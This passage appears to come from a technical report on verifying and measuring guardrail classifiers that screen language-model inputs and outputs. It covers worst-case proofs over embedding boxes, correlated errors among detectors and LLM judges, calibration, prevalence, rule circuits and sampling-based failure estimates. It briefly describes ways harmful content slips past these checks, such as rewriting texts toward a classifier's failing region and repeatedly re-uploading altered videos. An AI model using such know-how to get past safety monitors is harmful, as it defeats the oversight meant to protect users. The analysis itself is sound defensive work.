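| Can both hold for some text of any length, on an idealised transformer? | no general method exists for some classes of transformer |

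In their later paper, Chen and colleagues describe conflict detection as "empirical only for classifiers", which is a better phrase than "undecidable". It is still slightly too pessimistic, because a proof can be practical when it covers only part of a classifier.

### Verifying the last step of a guardrail

A *guardrail classifier* is a harm classifier that screens users' messages to a language model, the model's replies, or both. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three such classifiers from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They wanted to prove that each classifier catches a whole region of harmful content, not just the test examples.

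In each classifier, a transformer first converts the text into a vector. A small final part called the *head* then converts the vector into a score between 0 and 1. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) to the total *z*. Kezins and colleagues verified only the head. This avoids the enormous amount of computation needed to analyse the transformer, but their proofs begin with a vector instead of a text.

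The harmful region for each classifier is a box around the vectors it produces from 10,000 toxic exchanges in the ToxiGen dataset. A second version groups nearby vectors into clusters and gives each cluster its own box. A classifier passes if every point in a box scores above the classifier's threshold.

Although a box contains infinitely many points, the program needs to check only one. The sigmoid rises with *z*, so the score is lowest where *z* is lowest. Each coordinate contributes to *z* separately, and its contribution is lowest at the bottom of its range if its weight is positive and at the top if its weight is negative. The program can therefore find this worst-case point by going through the coordinates once, without a solver.

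For example, a head has weights (2, −1) and a bias of −0.5, and the box runs from 0.4 to 0.8 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.5 in the second. The worst-case point is (0.4, 0.5), where *z* = 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.2 and the score is 0.45. This proves that the classifier catches everything in the box at a threshold of 0.40, but at a threshold of 0.50 the point is a counterexample.

The counterexample doesn't show how serious the problem is. At a threshold of 0.50, the points that fail form a triangle in one corner that covers 6% of the box's area. That triangle may contain no harmful texts. Suppose the box came from three texts with vectors (0.4, 0.1), (0.6, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.5). Their scores are about 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65, so the classifier catches all three. The box includes the failing corner only because it covers every combination of values within the two coordinates' ranges,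 including combinations that none of the texts has.

Kezins and colleagues reduce this problem by rotating each box to follow the shape of the data. The three vectors in the example lie on a diagonal line, so a rotated box could shrink to that line, where the lowest score is 0.55. The weights rotate with the box, so the scores stay the same and the proof loses no precision.

The same approach could connect the classifiers to the rule layer. A score of at least 0.90 means a *z* of at least 2.20, and a score of at least 0.80 means a *z* of at least 1.39. If one transformer fed separate heads for violence, self-harm and news context, every condition in the example policy would become a linear inequality in the vector's coordinates. A solver could then search a box of violent content for any point the policy allows, including points where a high context score triggers R1. Kezins and colleagues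 did not need this step because each of their classifiers returns only one score.

### What the three classifiers failed to guarantee

None of the three classifiers passed. For each one, the program found a point inside the harmful region that scored too low, at both thresholds and with either one box or several. The table shows the results at the threshold that best balanced misses and false alarms. The last column comes from a probabilistic method.

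| Classifier | Threshold | Accuracy on 200 test samples | Lowest score of a known harmful sample | Estimated share of harmful region caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 90% | 0.070 | 55% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 80% | 0.002 | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 98.5% | 0.003 | 80% |

The low scores of known harmful samples confirm that the failures are real, as Kezins and colleagues say, but they also make the proof for the single boxes unnecessary. Each of those boxes contains all 10,000 samples, including one that scores 0.070 or less, so the box's lowest score had to be below the threshold. Running the classifier on the samples would have shown this. The smaller boxes are a better test because the clustering method can leave isolated samples out.

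Some of these samples are also odd. In one of the missed exchanges that Kezins and colleagues print, a reply about news articles from the Philadelphia area follows a list of insults about women. A classifier that judged the whole exchange might reasonably be less certain than one that judged only the insults.

Kezins and colleagues meant the other threshold to be strict. They set it at the lowest score among the test set's 100 harmful samples so that the classifier would catch them all. For BERT, this lowered the threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 and accuracy from 90% to about 70%, because many more benign samples scored above it. Even then, at least one of the 10,000 samples used to draw the boxes scored only 0.070, so the classifier missed it.

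The boxes also described harm poorly for the largest model. When Kezins and colleagues drew a box from 9,900 harmful samples and tested it on 100 new ones, Llama's box contained only 23 of them. Even if every point in that box had passed, the proof would have covered less than a quarter of the new harmful samples. GPT-2's box contained 83% of the new harmful samples but also many benign ones, and a low score would be correct in the parts of the box where benign texts lie.

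Kezins and colleagues' probabilistic method fitted one or more bell-shaped distributions to the harmful vectors and calculated how much of each distribution scores above the threshold. In the two-coordinate example, suppose harmful vectors are centred on (0.6, 0.3) and each coordinate varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then *z* has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.22. A threshold of 0.50 corresponds to *z* = 0, which is 1.8 standard deviations below the mean, so the classifier catches about 96% of the distribution.

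This percentage applies to the fitted distribution, not necessarily to real texts. BERT's classifier caught 86 of the 100 harmful test samples but only 55% of the distribution at the same threshold. Llama's caught all 100 samples but only 80% of the distribution. Either the bell shapes fit the vectors badly, or the classifiers miss a much larger share of the 10,000 samples than of the 100 test samples. Counting how many of the 10,000 score above the threshold would show which explanation is right.

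### From a vector back to a text

A counterexample in one of these boxes is a list of numbers. If that list is the final vector a model produced from a text, then in principle it identifies the text exactly. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in models like GPT-2 and Llama, two different texts almost certainly never produce the same final vector, and they found no match in billions of comparisons across six models. Kezins and colleagues write that turning a counterexample back into a text is "fundamentally impossible", because one vector compresses a whole passage, but this is too strong for vectors that come from a text.

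Recovering the text is easier in practice when the vectors at every position are available. These models process a text from left to right, so a program can try possible first tokens until one produces the right first vector, then move on to the second. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a related method on GPT-2 and recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token texts perfectly. A counterexample from Kezins and colleagues' method includes only the vector at the final position. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

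But these results all start from a vector that some text produced. They show that no two texts share a vector, which leaves open whether a given vector belongs to any text. A classifier with a maximum input length can receive only finitely many texts, so almost all points in a box correspond to no text. The worst-case point is especially unlikely to correspond to one because it is a corner of the box, where all of the hundreds or thousands of coordinates are at an extreme of their range.

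The counterexample matters in practice if a harmful text lies close enough to it to score below the threshold as well. An analyst could look for such a text by rewriting known harmful texts so that their vectors move towards the failing corner, then running the complete classifier on each version. A harmful text that scores below the threshold is a real miss, whatever the shape of the box. If the search finds none, the counterexample remains unexplained, because the search may have missed one.

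Successful proofs can also have little bearing on real text. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call the mismatch between regions of vectors and the meaning of sentences the *embedding gap*. They found that small regions are easier to verify but contain fewer unseen sentences, so many proofs can succeed while covering almost nothing anyone would write. Regions drawn around a sentence and its paraphrases were easier to verify and contained more unseen sentences than regions of a fixed shape around single sentences.

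A region can also contain sentences that don't belong there. In one example from Casadio and colleagues, a chatbot must recognise when users ask whether it is human. A language model rephrased such a question as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which asks something else. If this sentence's vector falls inside a verified region, the proof guarantees that the chatbot will misunderstand it. A box around threats could likewise contain a news report that quotes one, and a proof would then guarantee that the classifier flags the report.

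## Calculating a policy's error rate from its classifiers' error rates

The volume of a region in the cube of possible scores, such as the example policy's gap, differs from the share of posts in it because real scores cluster. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined nine guardrail classifiers and found that several gave most of their answers with 90% to 100% confidence, which means a harm score near 0 or 1. If all three scores of every post were within 0.1 of 0 or 1, every post would fall in the cube's eight corners, which make up 0.8% of its volume.

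To estimate how often a policy fails, an analyst needs frequencies measured on real content. The error rates of single classifiers are the easiest to obtain, but the policy's error rate also depends on how often the classifiers are wrong about the same items.

### Bounds that need no assumption about overlap

Suppose two detectors check the same 100 harmful items. The first misses 10 and the second misses 20. Let *x* be the number of items that both miss. If either detector can block an item by itself, the policy misses only those *x* items. If both must flag an item before the policy blocks it, the policy misses every item that at least one detector misses, which is 10 + 20 − *x* items.

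The value of *x* cannot be below 0 or above 10, because the first detector misses only 10 items.

| Overlap between the misses | Missed if either may block | Missed if both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| none (*x* = 0) | 0% | 30% |
| independent (*x* = 2) | 2% | 28% |
| complete (*x* = 10) | 10% | 20% |

*Independence* means that the second detector misses 20% of the items that the first one misses and 20% of the rest. The joint miss rate is then 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%.

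The same reasoning works for any two events A and B with probabilities *a* and *b*:

max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

max(*a*, *b*) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, *a* + *b*)

The upper limit for "and" holds because two events can't coincide more often than the rarer one occurs. The lower limit holds because P(A or B), which equals *a* + *b* − P(A and B), can't exceed 1. For example, if one detector misses 70% of items and another misses 60%, at least 30% of items are missed by both. According to *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard* (Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra, 2026), the limits for "or" go back to George Boole, and Maurice Fréchet showed that they can't be narrowed without more information.

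If a policy blocks an item when either detector flags it, overlapping misses raise the policy's miss rate, because harmful content gets through only when both detectors miss it. If both detectors must flag an item before it is blocked, overlap lowers the miss rate, because a miss by either detector lets the item through, and an item that both miss counts only once.

False alarms follow the same formulas with the roles reversed. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested several language models as moderators on the same set of about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. The table gives the bounds for two of these models, with the result under independence in brackets.

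| Moderator | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B alone | 7.5% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B alone | 26.1% | 15.1% |
| Either may flag | 0–7.5% (2.0%) | 27.2–42.3% (38.2%) |
| Both must agree | 26.1–33.6% (31.6%) | 0–15.1% (4.1%) |

Hu released each model's decision on every item, so anyone choosing between these designs can count the actual overlap. The bounds are more useful when only the separate rates are available, but those rates must describe the same kind of content. If one supplier measured its miss rate on insults and another on coded threats, combining the two rates would not give a reliable result for either kind of content.

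### Bounds for the example policy

The policy can allow violent content that is not news and has a self-harm score *h* below 0.60 in two ways. R1 allows it if the context score *n* wrongly reaches 0.80. Otherwise, R5 allows it if the violence score *v* stays below 0.90. R3 can't apply because *h* is too low, and R4 never determines the outcome.

Suppose *n* reaches 0.80 on 3% of this content and *v* stays below 0.90 on 10%. Either error is enough for the policy to allow an item, so the policy allows between 10% and 13% of the content. If the errors are independent, it allows 1 − 0.97 × 0.90 = 12.7%. The range is narrow because the only unknown is how much of the 3% overlaps with the 10%.

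The interval is wider for violent news reports that the policy should allow. If *h* is below 0.60, R2 blocks such a report only when *n* is below 0.80 and *v* is at least 0.90. If *n* is below 0.80 on 30% of these reports and *v* is at least 0.90 on 50%, the policy blocks between 0% and 30% of them. If the two conditions are independent, it blocks 15%.

Bounds calculated from individual error rates can also fail to show an improvement. Suppose the repair described earlier puts R4 first, so that it blocks everything with *v* of at least 0.95. If *v* lies between 0.90 and 0.95 on 5% of the non-news items, the 3% with an inflated *n* could all be among them, so the upper bound stays at 13%. If the errors were independent, the allowed share would fall from 12.7% to 10.15%. The repair can only make the policy stricter, but how much it helps depends on which errors occur on the same items.

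### Adding pairwise rates

Suppose three detectors miss 10%, 15% and 20% of harmful items, and any one of them can block an item. From these rates alone, the policy could miss between 0% and 10% of harmful items. Now suppose a labelled sample shows how often each pair misses the same harmful item: 7% for the first and second detectors, 6% for the first and third, and 8% for the second and third.

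All three detectors can't miss the same item more often than any two of them do, so the policy misses at most 6%. It also misses at least 3%. Out of every 10 items that the first detector misses, the second misses 7 and the third misses 6. Those groups of 7 and 6 must share at least 3 items, which all three detectors miss. Multiplying the three miss rates would give 0.3%, a tenth of the 3% minimum.

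Theodore Hailperin found a general way to calculate such bounds. Three events divide all items into eight cells, like the regions of a Venn diagram with three circles. The share of items in each cell is unknown, but the shares can't be negative, they add up to 1, and each known rate is the sum of certain shares. For instance, the 7% above consists of the items that only the first two detectors miss plus those that all three miss. A *linear program* finds the largest and smallest values that a sum of shares can have under these constraints, and those values are the exact bounds.

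For a threshold policy, the boxes between the thresholds can serve as cells. The example policy has 12 boxes if we leave out the thresholds that only R4 uses. Its error rate for a type of content is the share of that content that falls in boxes where the policy makes the wrong decision. Using boxes also accounts for logical relationships, such as the fact that a score below 0.60 is always below 0.90.

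Suppose the content is violent, encourages self-harm and is not news, and the software allows by default. The known rates are:

- *v* is below 0.60 on 4% of items and below 0.90 on 10%.
- *h* is below 0.60 on 15%.
- *n* is at least 0.80 on 3%.

According to the linear program, the policy allows between 4% and 13% of this content. Measuring how often *v* is between 0.60 and 0.90 while *h* is below 0.60 narrows this range. If this happens on 3% of items, the policy allows between 7% and 10%.

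Some platforms might prefer a majority vote. Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, gives formulas for bounds on the probability that at least *k* of *n* events occur when only their separate probabilities are known. If three detectors miss 8%, 10% and 12% of harmful items, a majority vote could miss up to 15%, more than the worst detector alone. This happens if every missed item is missed by exactly two detectors, so that the 30 misses per 100 harmful items fall on 15 items. The majority vote could also miss as few as 0%, and would miss 2.8% if the detectors' misses were independent.

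Every additional event doubles the number of cells, so 20 events produce over a million. Kaski and colleagues proved that finding the exact bounds for "at least one of these events" is NP-hard, even if the known rates cover only single events and pairs. *Boole's probability bounding problem, linear programming aggregations, and nonnegative quadratic pseudo-Boolean functions* (2021) gives bounds computable in polynomial time, though they may be wider than the exact ones. A policy with a few thresholds doesn't need this shortcut. Contradictory rates from different samples would be a more common problem, because they leave the linear program with no solution.

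### How often classifiers make the same mistakes

Detectors often fail together because some content is difficult for all of them. Suppose 90% of harmful items are easy and 10% are hard, and each of two detectors misses 5% of the easy items and 55% of the hard ones. Each then misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both detectors miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25% of harmful items, more than three times the 1% expected if their errors were independent across all harmful items. People who disguise harmful posts increase this difference by raising the share of hard items.

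One way to describe the overlap is the correlation ρ between two detectors' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and positive if they tend to coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that both are wrong as:

*ab* + ρ √(*a*(1 − *a*)) √(*b*(1 − *b*))

For detectors that miss 10% and 20%, the joint miss rate is 0.02 + 0.12ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.25 raises the joint miss rate from 2% to 5%. The largest possible correlation for these two rates is about 0.67, which gives the maximum joint miss rate of 10%.

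Gorbett and colleagues measured how often pairs of language models both accept a false claim, using 15 models and five datasets. The researchers adjusted the models' thresholds before comparing them because the models were biased towards answering "yes". Both models in a pair then accepted 13.3% of the false claims. If their errors had been independent, this rate would have been 9.3%. The errors had a correlation of about 0.25, which added the other 4.0 percentage points.

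Choosing models from different developers helped only slightly. In tests with simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations, the error correlation was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. The formula shows that improving a detector's accuracy can help more than lowering the correlation. For the detectors that miss 10% and 20%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint miss rate from 6.3% to 5.1%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing the weaker detector with one that misses 10% reduces it to 4.2%.

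Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such case on average. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. By a standard formula for correlated samples, the nine votes carried about as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6.

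The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than the best single model at 71.8%. Independent voters with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. Kohli found that shared difficulty, measured by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about each item, explained only 6.8% of this shortfall, or 13.5% with finer groups. Some answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the correct answer was whatever most annotators chose.

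Other studies found similar patterns on multiple-choice questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined questions that both models in a pair got wrong. The two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (versus 33% by chance) and 42% of the time on another (versus 13% by chance). More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, so replacing old models with better ones may reduce errors while making the remaining ones more alike.

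A platform can't use these last percentages directly in its calculations, because two detectors that can only block or allow always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The policy's error rate depends on how often both are wrong, which the correlations from Gorbett and colleagues and from Kohli describe. However, their models judged claims and sentences, and the errors of harm classifiers may overlap more or less.

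Agreement between verdicts is a poor substitute for this measurement, because two accurate detectors usually agree just by being right. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three guardrail classifiers with filters that remove unwanted text from training data. One blocklist of words agreed moderately with the guardrails, scoring 0.25 to 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But among 257,210 sentences that no filter flagged, each guardrail classified between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe, often for reasons the filters did not cover, such as privacy. Detectors that look for different harms can back each other up well, though this study did not establish which verdicts were correct.

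A supplier's documentation may also use "independent" to mean something other than statistical independence. Hive writes that the scores from its separate model heads "are not correlated in and of themselves", but it defines its broad class for explicit images to include images that score high for sex toys or nudity. Conditions on these classes will fire on the same images by design, so multiplying their rates would be wrong.

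### Calibration

A rule's error rate depends on which side of the threshold each score falls, while calibration is how well the scores match observed frequencies. Researchers usually measure calibration with the *expected calibration error*. They group a model's answers by confidence, find the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average these differences, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 95% confidence, of which 85% are right, and 40 answers with 65% confidence, of which 60% are right. Its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

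Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine guardrail classifiers on 12 benchmarks. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4 points for users' prompts and 11.4 for models' replies. The classifiers were generally overconfident, and attacks could make this worse. On prompts written to get around a model's safety rules, the classifier WildGuard still separated harmful from harmless prompts well, but its calibration error was 34.9 points.

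*Temperature scaling* is a simple correction that converts a score *p* to its log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), divides that by a constant called the temperature, and converts the result back to a score. Hu fitted one temperature for each of six general-purpose models and reduced their calibration errors by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, which shows how overconfident the models were.

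This correction did not change any of the models' decisions, because the models flagged items that scored above 0.5, and a score of 0.5 stays the same at every temperature. It does affect rules with other thresholds. At a temperature of 2.7, a violence score of 0.99 becomes 0.85 and a score of 0.90 becomes 0.69. The policy's writers would have to lower R2's threshold from 0.90 to 0.69 to keep its decisions the same. If they left it at 0.90, R2 would apply only to content that originally scored above 0.997.

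A well-calibrated classifier can still make many errors. Among the five models in Hu's main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error, but it missed 54% of harmful items.

Even perfectly calibrated scores don't determine how often two harms occur together. Suppose 100 posts all score 0.5 for violence and 0.5 for self-harm. If both scores are calibrated, 50 posts are violent and 50 encourage self-harm. These could be the same 50 posts, leaving the other half harmless, or two separate groups, making every post harmful. Multiplying the scores gives 25 posts with both harms, but the true number could be anything from 0 to 50.

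A score that is right on average can also be wrong for the posts that meet a rule's other conditions. Suppose 90 of 100 posts that score 0.9 for violence are violent, as calibration requires. If 80 of the posts show no news context and 78 of those are violent, then only 12 of the 20 posts with news context are violent. A rule that tests for both violence and news context would use the 0.9 score for those 20 posts, although only 60% of them are violent. Checking calibration for each combination of scores takes far more labelled data. With three scores and ten ranges for each, there are 1,000 combinations, and many would contain few labelled posts or none.

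### Prevalence

Miss rates are calculated from harmful posts alone, and false alarm rates from harmless posts alone. To calculate what share of blocked posts are harmful, a platform also needs the *prevalence* of harm, the share of all posts that are harmful. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful posts (its *recall*) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Its *precision* is the share of flagged posts that are harmful. The table shows what happens to 100,000 posts at two levels of prevalence.

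| Prevalence | Harmful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 2,430 of 2,700 | 973 of 97,300 | 71% |
| 0.1% | 90 of 100 | 999 of 99,900 | 8% |

The classifier is equally good in both rows, but 11 out of 12 flagged posts in the second row are harmless. Precision measured on a test set that is half harmful is therefore a poor estimate of precision on a platform where harm is rare.

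Calibration also depends on prevalence. Suppose half the posts in a test set are harmful, and 90% of the posts that score 0.9 are harmful, which is odds of 9 to 1. On a platform where 1% of posts are harmful, the odds before looking at the score are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. If the classifier scores harmful and harmless posts the same way it did in the test, a post that scores 0.9 now has odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. Hu's temperatures also come from a balanced test set, so a platform would need to refit them or correct for its own prevalence.

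Requiring two classifiers to agree reduces false alarms, but by how much depends on how correlated their errors are. Suppose 100 of 100,000 posts are harmful (a prevalence of 0.1%), and each classifier catches 90% of harmful posts and flags 1% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, both flag 81 harmful posts and about 10 harmless ones, and precision rises from 8% for one classifier to 89%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25 on both harmful and harmless posts, both flag about 83 harmful posts and 257 harmless ones, and precision is only 24%. A moderate correlation has such a large effect because independent classifiers would both flag only 0.01% of harmless posts.

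Prevalence also affects which classifier a platform should choose. Hu compares moderators by the expected cost of their errors:

(1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the prevalence and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. At a prevalence of 5%, if both errors are equally bad, the weighted error is 0.12 for OLMo-2-7B, which rarely flags anything, and 0.18 for Qwen2.5-32B, which catches far more. If a miss is ten times worse, the weighted errors are 0.36 and 0.22, so the order reverses. With equal weights, a filter that never flags anything would have a weighted error of only 0.05, lower than either model's. A platform that moderates rare harms must therefore consider misses much worse than false alarms, and should choose its classifier using that weighting.

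### Rule circuits

Some systems calculate with probabilities inside the rule layer instead of comparing each score with a threshold. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) combines the scores for several kinds of harm into one probability that a text is unsafe. It does this using rules written by people, such as "self-harm implies unsafe" and "instructions for self-harm imply self-harm". Each rule has a weight for how strongly it should count.

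The system goes through every combination of true and false values for the harms and for "unsafe". For each combination, it multiplies together the classifiers' probabilities for those values, then multiplies the result by *e* to the power of the total weight of the rules the combination satisfies. The final probability of "unsafe" is the sum of these products for the combinations in which "unsafe" is true, divided by the sum for all combinations.

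For example, suppose a text has a probability of 0.6 for self-harm and 0.5 for unsafe, and the only rule is "self-harm implies unsafe" with a weight of 2. Since *e*² ≈ 7.39, the calculation is as follows:

| Self-harm | Unsafe | Product of probabilities | After applying the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.3 | 2.22 |
| true | false | 0.3 | 0.30 (breaks the rule) |
| false | true | 0.2 | 1.48 |
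| false | false | 0.2 | 1.48 |

The probability that the text is unsafe rises from 0.5 to (2.22 + 1.48) / 5.47 ≈ 0.68. With the right weights, several moderately suspicious scores can lead to a block even if none reaches its own threshold.

The number of combinations doubles with each added category. Kang and Li therefore also use a *probabilistic circuit*, which groups related categories and handles one group at a time. In their tests, this reduced the time for the rule calculation to 6% of what it was, with almost no loss in performance. On six benchmarks, the system separated safe from unsafe texts with an average score of 0.869, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.816 for taking the highest score from the same classifiers.

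R²-Guard needs a probability for every category, a list of rules and a weight for each rule. Its first step multiplies the classifiers' probabilities as if they were independent, so only the rules can represent how harms occur together. Weights learned from labelled texts can reflect real patterns of this kind. Kang and Li found that rules between strongly correlated categories received higher weights.

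Kang and Li also offer a method that needs no labelled texts. It draws scores evenly between 0 and 1, discards some logically inconsistent combinations, and labels an example unsafe if any harm score exceeds 0.5. This assumes that all the remaining combinations are equally common, and the labels contain no information about real content. The resulting weights performed about as well as learned ones on the two datasets used for the comparison. That supports using them to rank texts, but it doesn't show that a result of 0.68 means a 68% chance of harm.

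*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) applies a similar method to AI agents that act on websites. It extracts rules from policy documents and uses software tools and language models to decide whether each condition is true, such as whether the user has consented to a deletion. It then compares how well the weighted rules are satisfied with and without the proposed action, and permits the action if the difference is large enough. On the paper's own benchmark, it identified 90.1% of the broken rules and raised false alarms on 4.8% of safe cases.

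The calculation treats these conditions as either true or false. If a tool wrongly decides that the user gave consent, the system treats the consent as certain, and the final probability doesn't reflect the chance of that mistake. To include it, the designers would have to supply an error rate for each condition and information about which errors occur together.

### Probabilistic model checking

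A *probabilistic model checker* calculates how likely a system is to reach a certain outcome. Its user describes the system as a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them. PRISM, which access control researchers used for missing attributes, is one such program. Model checking is most useful for content policies when the outcome depends on several steps, such as repeated uploads, failed classifier calls and human review.

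Suppose someone keeps uploading slightly altered versions of a violent video until the example policy allows one. If each attempt independently has a 12.7% chance of success, the chance of getting through within five attempts is 1 − 0.873⁵ ≈ 49%. But small alterations might hardly affect the scores. In the extreme case, the policy allows every version of 12.7% of videos and no version of the rest, so the chance remains 12.7% however often the person tries.

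A model checker can calculate both results exactly. In the first case, the user enters the same probability for every attempt. In the second, the user has to define separate states for videos that the classifiers recognise and videos that they miss. An average error rate for single uploads fits both models. To choose between them, the platform would have to measure how often an altered copy succeeds after the policy has blocked the original.

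## Testing a policy on labelled samples

A platform can estimate its policy's *failure rate*, the share of harmful posts that the policy allows, by running a random sample of posts that people have labelled as harmful through the classifiers and the rules. The margin of error depends on the sample's size. The estimate already reflects how the classifiers' errors overlap, so the platform doesn't have to assume the errors are independent or calculate bounds from separate error rates. The TEST blocks in the Semantic Router's policy language check only a few chosen examples, so they can't show how common failures are.

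### How many items a test needs

Suppose the policy blocks all 300 harmful items in a random sample. Its failure rate may still be above zero, because a sample of this size can easily miss rare failures. If the policy fails on a fraction *p* of harmful items and the items are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%, so a policy that fails on 1% or more of harmful items would pass the test less than 5% of the time. In this sense, the test shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

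*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) applies the same calculation to small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. For 95% confidence, the upper limit on *p* is the solution of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. If a test on 3,000 items finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 items with no failures.

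If the policy fails on some items, the *Clopper–Pearson bound* replaces the rule of three. It is the failure rate at which the observed number of failures, or fewer, would occur 5% of the time.

| Failures | 95% upper bound with 300 items | Items needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |

The platform has to fix the sample size in advance, because adding items until the bound fell below 1% would give the policy several chances to pass. The items must also be independent. Three hundred uploads of the same 30 videos are closer to a sample of 30, and even a clean test on 30 items only lowers the bound to about 10%.

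Finding enough harmful posts is often the hardest part of the test. If 0.1% of posts are harmful, a platform has to label about 300,000 random posts to find 300 harmful ones, and about 30 million to find 30,000. User reports are a faster source, but they can distort the result because they include only harmful posts that somebody noticed and objected to. Sampling posts that the policy has already blocked would be worse, because the measured failure rate would be zero no matter how many harmful posts the policy missed.

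### Rare combinations of rules

A low overall failure rate can hide a fault that affects few posts. Suppose 1 post in 100,000 falls in the region where R1 of the example policy allows content that R2 or R3 would block. A random sample of 300,000 posts would contain about three such posts, and finding 300 would require sampling about 30 million.

However, the rules depend only on scores, which the software calculates for every post anyway. A platform can therefore search its logs for posts in the overlap and label only those. At 10 million posts a day, three days of logs would contain about 300 of these posts.

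Each overlap or gap that a solver finds in the rules is a condition on the scores, such as "*n* at least 0.80 and *v* at least 0.90", which an analyst can use as a database query to find matching posts. If none of 300 million independent posts match, the rule of three limits the share of posts that meet the condition to about 1 in 100 million, provided that future posts resemble past ones.

This approach finds only failures that show up in the scores. The beheading video that scored (0.40, 0.05, 0.10) has similar scores to millions of harmless posts, so no query based on the rules would single it out. The platform therefore still needs a sample of ordinary posts.

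### From a directed sample back to a rate

A sample that deliberately includes more posts from suspicious regions has a far higher share of harmful posts than the platform does. To correct for this, the analyst has to know each post's chance of selection and weight the post by one divided by that chance. If the platform labels 1 in 50 posts from a region, each labelled post counts as 50.

The table gives an invented example for 10 million posts that the example policy allowed, on a platform whose software allows by default.

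| Region | Posts | Labelled | Found harmful | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 overrides R2 or R3 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Gap | 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 5,000 |
| All other allowed posts | 9,989,900 | 1,000 | 1 | 9,990 |

In the labelled sample, 141 of 1,300 posts are harmful, or 11%. After weighting, the estimate is 15,030 harmful posts among 10 million allowed posts, or 0.15%. To calculate the failure rate, which is the share of all harmful posts that the policy allows, the platform also has to label a sample of blocked posts. If the policy had blocked 60,000 harmful posts, the failure rate would be about 20%.

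A single harmful post in the last row accounts for two-thirds of the estimated total. The 95% upper bound for one harmful post in 1,000 is 0.47%, which would mean about 47,000 harmful posts in that region. Labelling more posts in the overlap would not reduce this uncertainty, although the first row is enough to show that R1 has a problem.

Pinterest uses a continuous version of this method. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily for over a year. It selects each item with a probability proportional to its number of views multiplied by a risk score plus a small constant. Without the constant, items with a risk score of zero could never enter the sample, and no weighting could make up for their absence. A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise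 but doesn't bias it, because the weights correct for the unequal selection probabilities.

The system measures the share of views that go to violating content, so items with more views count for more. A language model labels the sample, which takes about a fifteenth as long as human review and costs less than a tenth as much.

Very unequal weights make an estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues monitor this with the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If 99 sampled items have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is 199² / 10,099 ≈ 4, so the 100 labels are about as informative as four equally weighted ones.

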